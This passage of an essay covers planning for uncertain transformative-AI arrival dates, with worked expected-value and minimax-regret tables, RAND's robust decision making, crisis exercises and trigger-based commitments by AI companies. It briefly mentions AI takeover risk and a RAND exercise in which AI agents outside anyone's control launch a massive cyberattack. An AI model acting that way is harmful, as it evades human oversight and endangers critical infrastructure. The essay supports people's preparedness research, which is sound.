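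A person would therefore need to reduce the risk of takeover by 29% to 54% more in the 2027 world to have the same leverage. Forethought thinks that researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately could probably do this. Donors probably couldn't, because new projects can't absorb tens of billions of dollars that quickly, so they should aim closer to 2035. Later dates look best for people trying to improve the world after a successful transition, since their work is wasted if AI takes over first. The contributors described several of their inputs as "illegible guesses", and said that on a different day they might have ranked the 2027 world highest.

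A researcher with a good estimate of her leverage still needs a forecast. Suppose she could reduce the risk twice as much if transformative AI arrives in 2027 as she could if it arrives in 2035, but success would be worth 1.4 times as much in the 2035 case. Her leverage is then about 1.4 times higher for 2027 (2 ÷ 1.4). If she thinks 2035 is one and a half times as likely, preparing for 2035 is slightly better.

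One campaigner for a pause in AI development thinks people spend far too much time on questions about when transformative AI will arrive, and that a plan upset by every new model was probably too fragile to begin with. The campaigner has seen people drop projects that would have had their greatest effect in 2029, spend months looking for something faster, and end up with something worse. The abandoned projects would have done some good before 2029, and would have had their full effect if transformative AI came later.

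That advice is sound for small changes in a forecast, but large ones can decide whether a slow project is worth starting. An advocate of reprogenetics, the use of genetic technology to influence the traits of future children, reports that several funders refused to support it because they thought AGI was coming too soon. If such work takes twenty years to pay off, it keeps 60% of its value when the chance of AGI by then is 40%, but only 10% when the chance is 90%.

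Ord recommends that each person specialise in the horizon that suits their skills and position, so that the community as a whole covers all of them. A senior official can act on next year's risks, while a student can prepare for the 2030s. The same applies to countries. Ord sees no point in starting a European alternative to American AI if transformative AI is two years away, but he thinks it could be the most important project of all if transformative AI is ten years away.

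### Three plans and two forecasts

An invented example shows how the choice depends on the forecast. A foundation can put all its money into measures that work within five years, such as emergency planning (Sprint). It can put everything into slow projects, such as new institutions and a treaty (Build). Or it can divide the money (Split). The first three columns give the benefit of each plan, in arbitrary units, for three possible arrival dates:

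| Plan | Within 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Later | Expected value, 31% early | Expected value, 60% early | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 10 | 2 | 1 | 4.0 | 6.7 | 11 |
| Build | 0 | 8 | 12 | 7.3 | 3.8 | 10 |
| Split | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 5 |

A plan's expected value is the average of its benefits, weighted by the probability of each date. The mixture of three views described earlier gives probabilities of 31%, 25% and 44%, so Build has an expected value of

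0.31 × 0 + 0.25 × 8 + 0.44 × 12 ≈ 7.3

That is the highest of the three. A foundation that expects early arrival, with probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%, should choose Sprint.

Minimax regret is a rule for people who don't trust any set of probabilities. A plan's regret is how much less it achieves than the best plan for the date when AI arrives. If AI takes more than twenty years, Sprint produces 1 unit and Build produces 12, so Sprint's regret is 11. The rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which here is Split.

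The foundation doesn't need a precise forecast to use expected value either. If the chance of arrival in 5 to 20 years stays at 25%, Build is best if the chance of earlier arrival is below about 39%, Split is best between 39% and 55%, and Sprint is best above that. The forecaster who couldn't decide whether to give Kokotajlo's early-date view a weight of 20% or 60% had estimates of the chance of arrival within five years that ranged from 23% to 39%. Build is best over almost all of that range and roughly ties with Split at the top. But if she treats METR's November estimate as evidence for the early view, as in the earlier example, her estimate rises to 42% and Split becomes the best plan, with an expected value of 6.3 against 5.9 for Build and 5.0 for Sprint.

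These results depend on the payoffs, and Split's are the most doubtful. If half the money always bought half the benefit, Split's payoffs would be 5, 5 and 6.5, and its expected value could never exceed that of the better of the other two plans. Its payoffs in the example are a little higher because the first grants in any area usually go to the best projects. But some projects are useless below a certain size. If dividing the money reduced Split's payoffs to 3, 3 and 4, it would have the lowest expected value on both forecasts. It would still be the best plan under minimax regret, with a largest regret of 8.

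Because minimax regret ignores probabilities, it selects Split even for someone who is 99% sure that AI will arrive within five years. Adding a new plan can also change which of the existing plans it selects. Suppose a fourth plan loses 1 unit if AI arrives early, gains nothing in the middle period and gains 20 if AI comes later. Split's largest regret rises from 5 to 13, so the rule now selects Build, whose largest regret is 10. Minimax regret is most useful for checking whether a plan would go badly wrong if AI arrived on a date that the plan's supporters have dismissed.

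The example also assumes the foundation can't influence the date. Another reader of Ord's essay thought people worried about AI put too little effort into delaying it, compared with safety research. For a foundation that has chosen Build, a treaty that moved ten percentage points of probability from the first period to the last would raise expected value by 1.2 units.

### Testing plans against many futures

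Since the early 1990s, researchers at RAND have developed a method called robust decision making for problems of this kind. Lempert and Popper, who began it, look for actions that would work reasonably well compared with the alternatives whatever happens. In Lempert (2021), the analyst starts with a proposed plan, uses a computer to test it under many possible futures, finds the conditions in which it fails, and revises it. This reverses the usual order, in which analysts predict future conditions, find the best decision for them, and then check how sensitive that decision is to the prediction.

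An analyst using this method for the foundation might start with Build and find that it fails whenever AI arrives within five years. The analyst would then move some money into faster projects and test the new plan. If the foundation insisted on at least 5 units whatever the date, only Split would pass. A full analysis would also vary the payoffs, the budget, the leading countries and anything else that might matter.

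Kokotajlo and Hanson could both accept the result of such a test, since they can agree that a plan fails if AI comes early without agreeing on how likely early arrival is. They might still disagree about how much to spend on protection against that failure, because that depends on its probability. But by then they would be arguing about a few identified weaknesses instead of the whole future.

The method has hardly been used in AI policy. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a 2026 project proposal on LessWrong, says its author knows of nobody using it for AI governance. It proposes software that would generate tens of thousands of scenarios and group together those in which a policy fails. One family of scenarios begins with a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan and varies whether the chip factories survive, whether the United States has stockpiled chips and whether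 the Dutch government will restrict exports of chipmaking machines. The author warns that if several policy groups used the same model, they would all share its blind spots.

Girven reports that RAND has run 52 sessions of crisis exercises, using nine scenarios, to prepare people rather than to predict what will happen. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four sessions about a huge cyberattack on the United States. Participants played senior members of the National Security Council, and learned in the second half that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. Their preferred responses depended on whom they blamed, and the response to China was incompatible with the response to terrorists or to a rogue AI. They wanted a quick way to identify the attacker, backup systems for essential infrastructure, and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised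 machines. The exercises showed experienced people what they would lack in a crisis, though four two-hour sessions can't show that these measures would work.

Measures like these are useful across a wide range of dates. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* calls investments "no regret" if they would benefit society whether or not a new risk materialises. Jackson (2026) makes a similar case for resilience in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, arguing that a country that develops advanced AI second could still end up ahead if it suffers less harm from accidents and misuse. For the foundation, such a measure would add something to all three columns. It would still cost money, so the foundation might have some regret about not spending it on something else.

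### Commitments that wait for a sign

A plan can also adapt to new evidence by including triggers, which are commitments made now that take effect when a stated sign appears, such as an AI system passing a certain test. People with very different timelines can agree on a trigger, because someone who expects transformative AI in 2100 gives up little by promising to act on a sign she doesn't expect to see for decades.

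AI companies already use triggers. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have linked stricter safeguards to their models' measured abilities. OpenAI acted on one of these triggers in September 2026, when it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026).

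Companies can also abandon such commitments. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Mengesha also objects that the companies make these plans separately, so in a crisis nobody would know what the others were about to do. He proposes a public register in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state in advance which signs would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. They could post bonds and lose the money if they failed to act. He cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people stopped contributing to a common fund when they didn't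 know where the threshold for catastrophe was, even though they understood the stakes and wanted to cooperate.

The sign is hard to choose. Suppose transformative AI has an 8% chance of arriving in a given year, and a sign would appear before 90% of arrivals but also in 10% of the years without one. When the sign appears, the chance of arrival is only 44%, so most alarms will be false. That may be good enough for a response that takes few resources, but repeated false alarms would damage confidence in one that takes many. A stricter sign would produce fewer false alarms but miss more arrivals.

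Secrecy makes the same sign much less useful. If it hides the sign in half of the arrivals that would have shown it, the sign gives no warning of 55% of all arrivals. A larger share of the alarms are also false, so the chance of arrival after an alarm falls to 28%.

A sign can also appear too late. Suppose a company fully automates its research a year before it builds transformative AI, and governments need eight months to respond. If they learn of the automation immediately, they have four months to spare, but if they learn of it six months later, roughly the usual gap between a working system and its release, they are two months short. In a software-only intelligence explosion that lasts twelve weeks, governments that need eight months could not respond in time even if they heard immediately.

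Suppose the foundation follows Build but prepares to switch to emergency measures when a sign appears. For an early arrival, the plan produces 7 units if the sign comes in time and nothing if it doesn't. Watching for the sign and keeping the emergency measures ready reduces the output for later dates by 1 unit each, to 7 and 11.

| How often the sign comes in time | Expected value, 31% early | Expected value, 60% early |
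|---|---|---|
| Always | 8.8 | 7.6 |
| Half the time | 7.7 | 5.5 |
| Never | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Best plan without a trigger | 7.3 (Build) | 6.7 (Sprint) |

If the sign is reliable, the trigger beats all three original plans on both forecasts. It remains worthwhile on the 31% forecast as long as the sign comes in time in about a third of early arrivals, but on the 60% forecast that share has to be more than three-quarters. So the people who most expect AI soon have the least reason to rely on a trigger, especially if they expect AI to come from a fast and secret research programme.

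Triggers would work better if they depended on what companies' private systems can do instead of what the public has seen. For example, a company could report to an outside authority when its AI was doing a stated share of its research. That wouldn't help with a project that no outsider knows about. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* accepts that where everyone has a reason to keep information secret, a sign may appear only when it is already time to act. The remaining option is to prepare for many scenarios, most of which will never happen.
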